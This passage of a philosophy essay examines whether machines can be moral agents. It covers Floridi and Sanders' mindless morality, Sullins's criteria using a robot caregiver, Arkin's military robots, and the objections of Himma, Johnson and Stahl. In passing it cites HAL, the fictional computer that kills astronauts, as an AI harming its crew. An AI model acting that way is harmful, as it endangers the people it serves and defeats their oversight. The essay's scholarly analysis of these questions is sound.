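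The second argument works only if the camera's level is the right one for deciding who is a moral agent. The viewer's failure to tell H from W is no evidence that it is, because the level contains no observable for understanding, intention or awareness and so could not register even a large difference in them. Similarly, a bathroom scale cannot distinguish a 70-kilogram person from a sack of cement of the same weight, but this does not show that being a person is a matter of weight. Floridi explains in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2003) that "erasing" observables raises the level of abstraction until it becomes impossible to tell two sources apart. Because erasing enough observables always produces this result, the result is not evidence about what was erased.

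An earthquake counts as an agent at the sparsest level, and Floridi concludes that this level leaves out too much. Critics of the camera's level argue in the same way. At that level a program and Alice are both moral agents, but programs are not moral agents, so the camera's level also leaves out too much. Floridi recognizes the form of this objection and answers that it works only if somebody can show that the conclusion about programs is untenable. That is a fair demand, because hardly anyone disputes that earthquakes are not agents, while many people dispute that programs are not moral agents. Still, it means that we can't use the video to decide whether programs are moral agents. That depends on whether Floridi can give independent reasons for leaving minds out.

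### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi answers five objections, four of which concern something that the camera's level of abstraction leaves out. The easiest to answer is that artificial agents have no goals. Engineers routinely build systems that pursue goals, and an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the camera's level. Both H and W would exhibit it, so the viewer still could not tell which was which. Floridi prefers to leave goals out anyway, because a level without them also suits groups and institutions. Floridi's reply works if a goal is a pattern of behaviour. Critics who mean that the program does not *want* anything are raising the next objection.

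One objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions and know what it is doing. Floridi calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition", mainly because he worries about privileged access. To use intentions as a test, an observer would need either a God's-eye view of the agent's mind or some inner intuition of it, and neither is easy to guarantee in practice. An explicit level of abstraction limits the analysis to what people can observe. Whether an agent means to play the "moral game", or knows that it is playing, matters only later, in deciding whether it is responsible.

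The worry is real, but it supports less than Floridi needs, because a feature can be relevant even when it is hard to detect. It may be hard to find out whether a defendant intended to kill, yet courts distinguish murder from accident by considering threats, preparations and what the person did next. The method of abstraction also allows intentions to be included. An observable need not be something that anyone can see, so an observer could include "intended the patient's death" and infer its value from behaviour. Leaving it out is therefore a decision about what matters, which the method does not require.

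The worry also applies when we assign responsibility. Floridi says that an agent is responsible for an action only if it has the right intentional states. If observers cannot access those states well enough to decide who is a moral agent, they cannot access them well enough to decide who deserves blame. If they can access them well enough to assign blame, lack of access is no reason to leave intentions out of the criteria for moral agency. Floridi could reply that we should find the source of a harm first and ask about its state of mind afterwards, as an accident inquiry does. That is a reasonable order for an investigation, but finding the source does not show whether it is a moral agent or a faulty part.

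Floridi also argues from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results. He says that for a consequentialist, human beings would remain moral agents even if one regarded them as zombies without feelings or intentions, because they would still raise or lower well-being. Many consequentialists would disagree. Utilitarians, for example, usually count animals as moral patients but not as agents, even though a dog can add to a household's happiness. They judge actions by results, but the actions they judge are typically those of beings that can understand reasons and choose between options.

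Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, make the same objection about present systems. They argue that an AI system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may have serious moral effects, but this does not show that it understands justice or harm. Like Brey, they distinguish mere behaviour from action, which must come from the agent's own mental states. They conclude that a machine can have a moral role without being a moral agent. Their distinction is the traditional one and Floridi knows it, so it will not convince anyone who already accepts mindless morality. But it identifies what premise 4 omits, since that premise counts anything a qualifying system produces as an action.

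In the book's last chapter, Floridi responds to the charge that he has confused being moral at some level of abstraction with being moral without qualification. He answers, as he does for autonomy, that critics should supply a better level. A critic can do so using only observed behaviour. Suppose the camera records several hundred cases and the hospital varies them, so that in some the patient has refused treatment, in others she has consented, and in others she is asking to die. An observer could then check whether H and W treat a refusal as a reason to stop, including in situations they have never met. This is still a level of abstraction in Floridi's sense, and Alice would do well at it. A program might do well too, but it would count as a moral agent because it had responded to moral considerations, which is a much stronger claim than that it had revised its procedures and somebody had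 died.

Floridi answers the objection that artificial agents are not free by arguing that they are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. He says they also pass the usual practical test, since they could have acted otherwise if they had chosen otherwise. He holds that they can choose otherwise because they have information and meet the three criteria for agency. He thinks this is enough, and is glad to avoid the debate about determinism.

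Non-determinism counts for little, because even a machine that draws beads at random has it. The practical test is more plausible, since many philosophers believe that human freedom amounts to something like it, but it relies on the word "chosen". MENACE would have taken a different square if a different bead had been drawn, yet few people would describe this as MENACE choosing differently. Whether a system chooses is part of what the critic doubts, and the test cannot settle this because it can only show that a system is free if the system already chooses.

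### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi thinks only one objection to his level of abstraction is strong. The objection is that artificial agents can't be held responsible, since nobody scolds an app and it would be ridiculous to put one on trial. If moral agents must be things we can hold responsible, then artificial agents are not moral agents.

Floridi separates two reasons for not holding an agent responsible. It may be unfair, because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense, because the agent is not the kind of thing that can be responsible. The objection concerns the second reason. Floridi accepts that blaming software makes no sense, but denies that anything about its moral agency follows from this. He says his opponents assume that every moral prescription amounts to assigning responsibility, which he calls "a juridical fallacy".

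In its place, Floridi distinguishes accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is morally qualifiable. An accountable agent is also responsible, and so open to praise and blame, only if it has the right intentional states. Floridi applies this to HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If HAL meets the conditions for agency, it is accountable for the deaths, but one could blame it only if it also had a mental life.

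Other philosophers use "accountable" differently. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma treats it as a synonym for "morally responsible", and regards this as a comparatively uncontroversial claim about the concept. For Himma, it is therefore a contradiction to call an agent accountable but not morally responsible, as Floridi does with a hospital program.

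Floridi does not keep to the definition of accountability everywhere. He writes that parents may still be responsible for how their adult children behave although they are not accountable for it, since nobody will send them to prison if their son turns out to be a serial killer. But if every responsible agent is accountable, parents who are not accountable for the murders cannot be responsible for them either. The remark about prison also suggests the ordinary meaning of "accountable", having to answer to somebody. The example becomes consistent if the parents are responsible for their son's upbringing, of which they are the source, and not for the killings. Engineers would likewise be responsible for designing and releasing a system, and the system would be accountable for what it then did.

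Three cases are supposed to show that there can be moral agents without responsibility.

Parents judge what small children do long before the children are responsible, and in doing so identify them as the sources of good and bad actions. Floridi admits that children might be a special case because they will become responsible later, so he turns to dogs that find missing people. The dogs save lives and receive praise and rewards, though for them it is a game. Floridi says that we rightly identify them as moral agents. His third case is Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. Oedipus was not responsible for these evils but was still their only source, and Floridi takes this tension to be part of what tragedy is.

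Oedipus is the least useful of the three cases. He was an intelligent adult who knew that he was killing a man but not that the man was his father. He escapes blame because he lacked information, an excuse of the kind Floridi has just set aside as irrelevant. The case shows that someone who can be responsible may not be responsible for a particular act. It does not support the idea that something that could never be responsible for anything might be a moral agent.

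Rescue dogs are a relevant case, because no dog will ever deserve blame. But most people would describe a rescue dog as a well-trained animal that does a great deal of good, and would not say that it had acted rightly. Critics reject the inference from "this dog is the source of something good" to "this dog is a moral agent", and the example adds no argument for it. Children give Floridi the best support. People do tell a four-year-old that hitting is wrong, and they often mean it literally. Semler uses this kind of case to build a category of agents who can do wrong without deserving blame. But a four-year-old has intentions and some idea of what "wrong" means, so the example shows at most that moral agency does not require full responsibility, not that it does not require a mind.

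Floridi and Sanders reach the same position by another route in their 2001 paper, where they disagree with the philosopher John Kekes. Kekes holds that evil actions always reflect badly on whoever performs them, even when the agent neither chose nor understood them. To maintain this, he gives up the principle that "ought" implies "can", according to which nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi and Sanders keep the principle. They conclude that some evil actions come from agents who are not responsible for them, and call such evil gratuitous. This choice is reasonable and fits how people talk about plagues, but it does not require the source of a gratuitous evil to be a moral agent, since a plague is not one.

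### A threshold for good and evil

If artificial agents can do good and evil without deserving praise or blame, we need another way to evaluate them. Floridi proposes a *threshold function*, which takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns a number. People agree in advance on a limit, the *tolerance*. The agent is morally good if the number never exceeds the tolerance, and morally bad if it does. For a thermostat that looks after hospital patients, the function could measure how far the patients' actual well-being is from what it ought to be.

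For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly, with a tolerance of 1 percent. Suppose that in the first 1,000 messages the filter discards 3 that its owner wanted and lets through 6 pieces of junk. Its error rate is 0.9 percent, so it is good. In the next 1,000 it makes 11 errors, or 1.1 percent, so it is bad over that stretch. Over all 2,000 messages its error rate is exactly 1 percent, which does not exceed the tolerance, so it is good.

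The verdict therefore depends on how many messages one counts, which Floridi's definition does not specify. The definition requires that the value never exceed the tolerance "at any time". A filter that gets its first message wrong has an error rate of 100 percent at that moment, so if the rate is calculated over all messages so far, the filter permanently fails the definition. Under the stricter 2004 abstract, an agent is evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold. In his book, Floridi considers that standard unrealistic for a filter that keeps learning, and he prefers a fixed percentage of errors. An owner could reasonably ignore the first few weeks or count only the latest 1,000 messages.

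The same difficulty had come up in the 2001 paper, where Floridi and Sanders held that evil belongs primarily to actions, and that one can call an agent evil only derivatively, if most of its actions are evil. Since an agent's possible actions have no natural end, the judgement has to cover a limited period or rest on a prediction. The threshold makes the standard exact, but someone still has to choose the period.

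A simple percentage also treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose another filter discards no wanted messages and lets through 14 pieces of junk in every 1,000. At 1.4 percent it counts as bad, while the filter with 9 errors counts as good, although most people would rather see 14 advertisements than miss 3 letters, one of which might be from a hospital. If a lost letter counts as 10 errors and a piece of junk as 1, the first filter scores 36 and the second scores 14, which reverses the ranking. The mathematics does not determine the weights. Floridi accepts this, since he says that human agents set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement.

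Setting a threshold requires people to state what they expect of a machine, which is useful whatever one thinks about moral agency. But a threshold would be just as useful for a kitchen scale that has to be accurate to within 5 grams. Calling a filter "morally good" when it meets its tolerance means that it does well what its owners think it ought to do.

### Censure

Floridi then asks what to do with artificial agents that fail. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has sixteen principles for ordinary members, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Floridi thinks that all of them except improving public understanding make sense for artificial agents. People who break such rules face various forms of censure, and he lists a counterpart for each:

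| Human agents | Artificial agents |
|---|---|
| Social disapproval, to change and monitor behaviour | Monitoring and modification |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without backup |

He observes that antivirus programs already offer much the same choices when they find an infected file, letting the user repair, quarantine or delete it.

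Censure also raises the question of whether, when one copy of a program does something terrible, its owners should delete only that copy or every copy. Floridi says that if all copies will behave identically, whatever justifies deleting one justifies deleting them all. But he is discussing agents that learn, and their copies may not keep behaving identically. Two filters that were identical when installed may differ considerably after a year of different mail. He also suggests that societies may eventually need agencies to police artificial agents, as they have police and courts for people.

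This works as a scheme for controlling dangerous software, but it is less clear why it counts as censure. Disapproval affects a person who understands that others disapprove, and on Floridi's own account a quarantined program does not understand this. He says elsewhere that re-engineering a harmful machine is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. If so, the first row of the table compares reproaching a person with repairing a machine. Antivirus software also deletes infected files that nobody considers agents, so a file can receive any of the three treatments without being a moral agent.

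The fifth and last objection Floridi considers is that, even if he is right about everything else, counting machines as moral agents may gain us nothing. He replies that it lets people stop looking for a guilty human whenever something goes wrong. There may be no such person, because teams write software, managers shape it, programmers borrow components, and programs interact in ways that nobody could foresee. He also thinks that counting machines as moral agents corrects a bad habit of reasoning, in which people conclude that if nobody is responsible there is no moral agent, and that if there is no moral agent nothing can be done.

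That reasoning would be a mistake, but the engineers who raise the river bank avoid it without calling the river a moral agent. They identify the source of the danger, judge that it is bad and act. If people can do the same with a hospital program, the advantage Floridi describes comes from looking carefully for causes, and he would need a further reason to call the program a moral agent.

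## Sullins's three questions about a robot

Engineers can deal with a harmful program without calling it a moral agent, so anyone who wants to call it one needs a further reason. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher Sullins looks for that reason in how people have to describe what some robots do. He starts with nursing. A nurse has duties and rights in dealing with patients, and Sullins asks whether these carry over when a robot does the nursing. Perhaps they do not, and the robot's human appearance or clever programming fools us into thinking they do. Perhaps the situation is only partly moral, because the robot lacks something that full moral agents have. Sullins rejects both answers. He holds that the situation is new but really moral, and that a robot can be a moral agent in it without being a person.

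### Tools and guide dogs

According to Sullins, most moral theorists who discuss technology think in terms of a user, a tool and a victim. When someone harms another person with a tool, we blame the user. If a robot is only a tool, the blame for what it does falls entirely on its users and designers.

Sullins thinks this model fails even for a technology that is thousands of years old. If technology means bending nature to human ends, domesticated dogs are a technology. Yet people praise a good guide dog as well as its trainer, and Sullins thinks the dog deserves it, for either of two reasons. The less controversial one is that anything that performs its function well has as much moral value as the actions it makes possible. The more controversial one is that dogs have wants and well-being of their own, which may give them rights and "possibly some meagre moral responsibilities".

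The less controversial reason would also apply to a white cane, which performs its function well and helps its owner across the same roads, but nobody praises a cane. The difference is presumably that the dog notices the traffic and wants things. So the guide dog is a problem for the simple model because it has a mind of some kind, which Sullins later says a robot does not need. Sullins admits that no robot of the time, or of the near future, could match a guide dog's mental abilities, and claims only that some had more in common with the dog than with a hammer. That may be true of their behavior, but it doesn't follow that they shared whatever earns the dog its praise.

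Sullins accepts the simple model for telerobots, which are machines that someone operates from a distance, such as NASA's Mars rovers and the Predator drone. Humans make all the major decisions, so they supply the moral reasoning and take the praise or blame. The remaining worry is that distance may make it easier for an operator to decide to harm people.

An autonomous robot, by contrast, makes at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming. These may be as mundane as a robot vacuum cleaner's choice of route or as difficult as a hypothetical robot caregiver's choice between a patient's interests and its own. Like Floridi and Sanders, Sullins compares the programmers to parents, who are not the only cause of what their children do. The robot is therefore "a possible location for moral agency", alongside its programmers, builders, marketers and users. But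 being part of the cause does not by itself make the robot a moral agent. If a gardener plants a tree too close to the road and a storm blows it onto a car, the storm is part of the cause without being a moral agent.

### PERI drops the globe

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on artificial intelligence and logic, thinks that no robot could ever be a moral agent. Bringsjord's laboratory has a robot called PERI that either holds on to a globe or drops it. Holding on represents doing something morally good, and dropping it something bad. As Sullins reports it, the argument comes to this:

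1. Either PERI's program settles whether it drops the globe, or a random factor in the program does.
2. If the program settles it, the people who wrote the program made the choice.
3. If a random factor settles it, nobody made the choice.
4. So PERI never chooses freely, and neither does any other robot.
5. A moral agent must be able to choose freely.
6. So no robot can be a moral agent.

Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program humans too, producing our beliefs, goals and desires. If the argument disqualifies PERI, it also disqualifies us, even though we are moral agents. Sullins concludes that the strong kind of free will Bringsjord requires, "whatever that turns out to be", is a red herring.

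This answers the general argument. Either earlier causes or something undetermined settles what a person does, and if neither leaves room for choice, nobody ever chooses anything. Bringsjord could say that a free human choice is neither determined nor random, but he would then have to explain what it is and why a machine could not make one. He could instead accept that humans fail the test. Sullins found one writer who does, Joseph Emile Nadeau. Nadeau holds that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a strictly logical theorem prover can do this. Few people will want to accept his view, on which androids with theorem provers for brains would be the first moral agents on earth.

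The comparison between upbringing and programming is weaker. PERI's programmers wrote the instruction that makes it let go, whereas parents can only influence what a child cares about. The child may later reject that influence, as when someone from a family of thieves sees what stealing does to people and stops. Nothing suggests that PERI would hold on to the globe if somebody's foot were underneath.

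This difference counts against PERI but not against every possible robot, because a machine that learns can acquire dispositions that nobody wrote. The reply refutes the claim that robots could never be moral agents, but it doesn't show that PERI is one. Sullins doesn't need PERI to qualify, and it wouldn't under the criteria that follow, since its program explains everything it does.

### What the questions require

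Sullins asks three things about any autonomous robot:

- Is it significantly autonomous?
- Is its behaviour intentional?
- Is it in a position of responsibility?

If the answer to all three is yes, at a reasonable level of abstraction, the robot is a moral agent.

Sullins uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, meaning that no other agent directly controls the robot. The robot cannot be a telerobot, even temporarily. Sullins doubts that even humans have autonomy in any stronger sense. The better a robot is at achieving its goals, the more agency it has. Bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses are all autonomous in the engineering sense, so autonomy alone does not make something a responsible moral agent. When several machines act together, the questions apply to the group, and so does any praise or blame.

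A robot's behaviour counts as intentional if it is so complex that we are "forced" to fall back on everyday talk of a disposition or intention to do good or harm. The robot's actions have to seem deliberate and calculated, but they need not be deliberate in any philosophically rigorous way.

A robot is in a position of responsibility if it fills a social role that carries duties and we can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it "believes" it has a duty to someone. This belief may be merely apparent, just part of the program, provided that it drives how the robot handles moral problems. "Responsibility" here means having a duty, not deserving praise or blame.

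Sullins's terms "autonomy" and "intentionality" are easy to misread, because he requires neither self-government nor consciousness. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of work on building ethics into machines, summarizes his requirements alongside definitions of autonomy as "the capacity for self-government" and of intentionality as a feature of "many, if not all, conscious states".

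Sullins is also inconsistent about how many yeses a robot needs to count as a moral agent. The discussion of autonomy ends by saying that when a robot's independent action causes moral harm or good, "we can say the machine has moral agency". A few paragraphs later, before raising the question about responsibility, Sullins writes that a robot whose harmful or helpful actions seem deliberate "is a moral agent". The most sensible reading is that, for Sullins, moral agency comes in degrees and only a robot with three yeses has it in full.

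### The caregiver

The main example is a robot that cares for elderly people. Sullins reasons that because a human nurse is a moral agent, a machine that carried out the same duties and met the three conditions would be one too.

Suppose a robot reminds a patient called Ruth to take a pill every evening. If a timer sets off the reminder, the robot is autonomous, because nobody is steering it, but we can explain what it does by the timer, without mentioning intentions. Now suppose Ruth refuses the pill. The robot asks why, learns that the pill makes her dizzy, tells her doctor, and stays close when she walks to the bathroom. It won't discuss her illness with a curious neighbour, and it abandons the washing-up when it hears her fall. It is hard to describe this robot without saying that it is trying to keep Ruth safe, or to explain its discretion without saying that it thinks it owes her something.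 On Sullins's account, it would be a full moral agent even if it had no experiences at all.

Sullins wrote in 2006 that no such robot caregiver was yet available. The robots of the time could clean a floor unsupervised, but they did nothing that only a sense of duty could explain. In his view, a machine that has autonomy and apparent intentions but falls short of the caregiver still deserves moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy it or get in its way. They would not have to treat it as an equal, and they should not employ it as if it were a full moral agent. Sullins nevertheless calls the modest robots of the time moral agents "of a sort", under some levels of abstraction but not others. At the other extreme, a robot with clearer intentions and a finer sense of responsibility than most people might have a higher moral status than ours. Sullins takes from the philosopher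 Eric Dietrich the idea that engineers could copy the human mind without the nasty tendencies that evolution gave it.

One weakness of the caregiver example is that it relies heavily on the role being a good one. Suppose the nursing home has a rule that staff should sedate troublesome residents, and the robot follows it as faithfully as its other rules. The robot would still be in a position of responsibility, and it would be a moral agent acting wrongly, as a nurse would be. Acting wrongly doesn't count against its being a moral agent. But the nurse could come to see that the rule is wrong, and none of the three questions requires the robot to be capable of this. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes similar functional criteria for language models, also requires "moral imagination," which includes the ability to criticize flawed norms. Its example is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks it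 is his duty to turn in a runaway slave and finds that he can't do it.

### Where Sullins parts from Floridi and Sanders

Sullins presents the account as building on the mindless morality of Floridi and Sanders, but the differences are considerable.

| | Floridi and Sanders | Sullins |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can change state without a direct outside stimulus | No other agent directly controls it |
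| Learning from interactions | Required | Not required |
| Apparent intention to do good or harm | Not required | Required |
| Social role with duties | Not required | Required |
| Real mental states | Not required | Not required |
| What moral agency brings | Accountability, without praise or blame | Rights and responsibilities |

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), one contributor points out that Floridi and Sanders describe their three properties in quantitative terms that suit computer science. Sullins relies on the words people use to describe each other.

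Floridi and Sanders disagree with Sullins about an email filter that learns what its owner wants. Suppose it throws away a letter from a hospital. Floridi and Sanders count the filter as a moral agent for anyone who can't see its code. Of Sullins's criteria, it meets only autonomy, because we can say that it mistook the letter for junk without supposing that it meant any harm or thought it owed its owner anything.

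Sullins's criteria also sometimes include a robot that Floridi and Sanders's exclude. Suppose the caregiver's program cannot change after delivery, and the robot clears its memory before each new patient. It may still do everything it did for Ruth. But its interactions never change its rules, so for Floridi and Sanders it is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent of any kind. Sullins would count it as a full moral agent. His verdict seems better, at least if moral agency depends only on behaviour, since a human nurse who became unable to learn anything new would still be capable of right and wrong.

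The two accounts also differ on what follows from moral agency. Floridi's HAL can be accountable for its killings without being open to blame, whereas Sullins gives a robot that meets the three conditions "moral rights as well as responsibilities". That is a lot to grant on the basis of apparent states. The computer ethicist James Moor, whose classification *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes, calls something a "full ethical agent" only if it can make explicit ethical judgements and is generally competent to justify them. An autopilot designed for safety is only an implicit ethical agent. On Sullins's account, the caregiver could get full status without ever justifying anything.

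Giving a robot rights is harder to defend than giving it responsibilities, in the sense of duties. It makes sense to say that someone who beats a guide dog wrongs it, because the dog has a well-being to damage. A robot that only appears to want things may have no well-being, however well it treats Ruth. But we can sensibly require it to look after her whether or not it minds.

### Forced to speak of intentions

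Sullins's account depends heavily on the word "forced". He observes that people easily anthropomorphize robots, and someone who says that the vacuum cleaner hates the hall rug is not forced to say so. It therefore matters who must be unable to explain the robot's behavior without referring to intentions. If a puzzled customer is enough, the robot has the same problem as the spam filter, because it stops qualifying once the customer learns from the manual how it works.

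If a robot passes Sullins's test of intentionality only when its own engineers must attribute intentions to it to explain its behaviour, some robots will fail. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, the roboticists Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that engineers can know a military robot's "beliefs", and perhaps even inspect them, as long as the robot represents them explicitly and does not learn. Engineers who can read the rules that made such a robot fire do not have to guess at its intentions.

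The caregiver is a better case. Someone who knew all of its code could in principle work out every movement of its arms. But they would have to simulate a great many situations to learn what anyone can say in a sentence, that if Ruth falls, the robot will find some way to get help. This holds in the kitchen or the garden, and whether or not the telephone works. Engineers predicting how the robot would behave in an untested house would probably use that sentence too. When people who understand the mechanism still need a description to predict new cases, the description captures a real pattern in the robot's behaviour and doesn't just fill a gap in their knowledge. Saying that the vacuum cleaner hates the rug fails this test, because the next morning it goes straight back to the rug.

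If we read it strictly, the condition can show more than a limit in the observer, but it still doesn't show that the robot is a *moral* agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls something an "intentional system" if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. As *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, Dennett thinks that every moral agent must be an intentional system but that an intentional system need not be a moral agent. A chess program, for example, reliably behaves as if it wanted to win, but we don't judge it morally. Sullins notes that Dennett would require a culpable machine to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires.

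Sullins can answer that the caregiver also behaves as if it had duties, which a chess program does not. That is a real difference, but still one of behaviour. His response is that nobody can prove that humans have intentions in the strongest sense either. This is true, but we rarely need proof. A bark behind a door is good evidence of a dog, but much weaker evidence if we know that the owner has installed an alarm that plays recorded barking. The makers of a caregiver robot set out to produce caring behaviour, so that behaviour is weaker evidence of intentions than the same behaviour in a nurse. Sullins could say that it doesn't matter whether the robot really has intentions. But then the difficulty of proving that humans have them is irrelevant, and he needs a separate argument that appearances are enough. Defenders of stricter accounts think nobody can supply one.

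### Arkin's complaint

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who designs ethical controls for military robots, objected that the view "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". Sullins quotes this remark in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), the revised version of the essay.

Arkin wants someone to be responsible for every unlawful killing. In the system that Arkin and colleagues designed, the operator must read each rule that would oblige the robot to use lethal force on a mission and tick a box to accept it. The robot does not learn during the mission, and only a human may override the laws of war. If it still kills someone unlawfully, the people who designed, deployed and commanded it are responsible, because they controlled its beliefs. If the robot were also a moral agent, each of them could blame it instead.

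Sullins says it will be some time before we meet machines that we recognize as moral equals, though we should grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. Until then, he argues, we should treat robots used in policing and war as we treat guard dogs. For him, the most significant moral question is whether to own and operate such a robot, and "the majority of the praise or blame" belongs to the owners and operators.

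For the robots of the time, this gives Arkin nearly everything he asked for. It doesn't explain how to divide the blame once a robot does qualify, which is unsurprising because the passage was already in the 2006 version, before Arkin complained. Nor does Sullins say who gets the rest of the blame if the owners get only the majority. When a guard dog mauls a visitor, we don't think the dog's part in it reduces the owner's guilt. Sullins could have given the better answer that blame is not a fixed quantity. Two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty, so counting a robot as a wrongdoer need not excuse anybody else.

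People's tendency to blame robots also complicates the matter. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, yet 40 percent held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. They blamed it twice as much as a robot under a soldier's control. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. Opinion polls can't settle who deserves blame, but a court martial would have to deal with the same tendency.

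In the same survey, 59 percent thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin and colleagues go further and say it has a right, "even a responsibility", to refuse. That sounds much like the duties Sullins has in mind, and a robot that acted on it would partly answer his question about a position of responsibility. Arkin can accept this and still object to the conclusion, because a robot can have a duty to refuse unlawful orders while the people who built and sent it bear all the blame if it fails to refuse.

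## Stricter accounts of moral agency

Several philosophers would deny that a robot like Sullins's caregiver is a moral agent, even if observers could not tell its care from a human nurse's. They disagree about what it lacks, so a machine that satisfied one of them might not satisfy another. The proposed requirements include consciousness, the ability to form intentions freely, an understanding of what the machine's data mean, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and the right kind of past.

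### Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong

Himma sets out what he takes to be the generally accepted view, on which two capacities are each necessary for moral agency and together sufficient for it. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that the agent is the direct cause of what it does. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen to hit the next person he meets. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities:

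- understanding concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible" at least minimally;
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, for example that the object one is pointing at someone's head is a loaded gun;
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases, so that one can tell that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

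This list doesn't mention consciousness, but it still excludes the hospital program in Floridi's example, because a program can revise its procedures as patients live or die without having any concept of wrongness. A more capable program might appear to have all four abilities, judging by its answers and conduct. Himma would still exclude it if it were not conscious, because he thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness. Free choice, in his view, requires being able to deliberate consciously. He concludes that whether artificial moral agents are possible depends on whether machines can be conscious.

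Himma's best argument for this is that to be a moral agent is to be accountable for what one does, and that it makes sense to hold something accountable only if it can feel things like pride and shame. Locking a program away on a disconnected server would protect the public, but if the program feels nothing, it is hard to see how this could punish it.

The argument gives a good reason not to bother punishing unconscious machines, but a weaker reason to think that they cannot do wrong. People condemn Stalin although he is dead and can no longer feel ashamed, and this does not seem irrational. Himma could answer that Stalin was able to feel shame when he gave his orders. But then blame depends on what Stalin was like when he acted, and the pointlessness of censuring something that feels nothing does not explain why. Himma would have to show that the capacity for shame is part of what made the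 orders Stalin's own wrongdoing.

### Intending to act

Johnson, in *Computer Systems* (2006), does not rely on consciousness. Johnson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, starts from the usual theory of what makes a piece of behaviour an action open to moral judgement, and finds five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
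2. The agent does something outwardly, for instance by moving its body.
3. The internal states cause this behaviour and direct it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a patient, which it can harm or help.

In Johnson's view, a computer can meet every condition for moral agency except the one about mental states. When a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, changes inside the computer cause an outward event that harms a patient. But computers do not have mental states, and even if we called some of their states "mental", they would lack an intending to act, which Johnson traces to an agent's freedom.

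Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act, that Jack did not, and that the difference comes from their freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

Defenders of artificial moral agents can reply that some programs are non-deterministic too. Johnson answers that this may make them free in some sense, but that we cannot know whether they are free in the way people are. That may be true, but it does not support her conclusion that computer systems can never be moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that a machine's freedom resembles ours.

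The example of John and Jack also raises the same problem as PERI, the robot that drops a globe. If John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires, and nothing else about them explains why only John fired, his decision looks like a random event. If something else does explain it, such as a difference in temperament, Johnson has to say why a machine could not have something comparable.

Johnson is more persuasive about what computers are. She thinks that most philosophers have wrongly put machines in the same category as rocks and rivers, which are outside morality. But people design machines to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Johnson calls this a machine's "intentionality", which in her usage does not imply that it has a mind.

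Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. So the landmine is a *moral entity*, something we can evaluate morally, whereas a falling rock would be morally neutral. But the landmine is not a moral agent.

According to Johnson, the same holds for a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm, even if it learns which techniques work best. The program learns only as its designer programmed it to. If the designer and the user cannot predict what it will do, they have taken a risk by releasing it.

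Johnson's idea of a moral entity provides much of what Floridi wanted from artificial moral agents, since it lets people judge a machine's behaviour to be bad without first finding a guilty person. But she wants every evaluation to cover the designer and the user as well, so for this debate she rejects any level of abstraction that separates the machine from the people who make and use it.

Still, a machine's connection to human purposes cannot disqualify it from moral agency. An army trains a soldier, arms him and posts him to a village for its own purposes, but if he shoots a prisoner, he has done wrong, whatever we say about his officers. Johnson would reply that the soldier could have refused. She would be right, but her case against the machine would then depend entirely on freedom, the least clear part of her account.

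### Grasping what the data mean

According to Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), computers fall short of moral agency because they lack understanding. Information is commonly defined as data with meaning. A moral agent needs information about its situation, and Stahl argues that computers have only data.

To give computers the best possible chance, Stahl assumes that moral statements can be true or false, so that moral judgement need not depend on feelings. A computer might then be good at moral judgement. It could add up the expected benefits and harms of an action faster than a human could, and check whether everyone could act on a given rule, as Kant requires. It would also have no friendships to bias its judgement.

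A machine would also need to know which facts matter. To judge someone who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street, we might need to know whether a reckless skater was heading for her, whether she had asked for a push, or whether the person pushing her wanted a lorry to hit her. Every situation contains endless facts, and Stahl holds that no algorithm can determine in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they grow up among other people and take part in situations like these.

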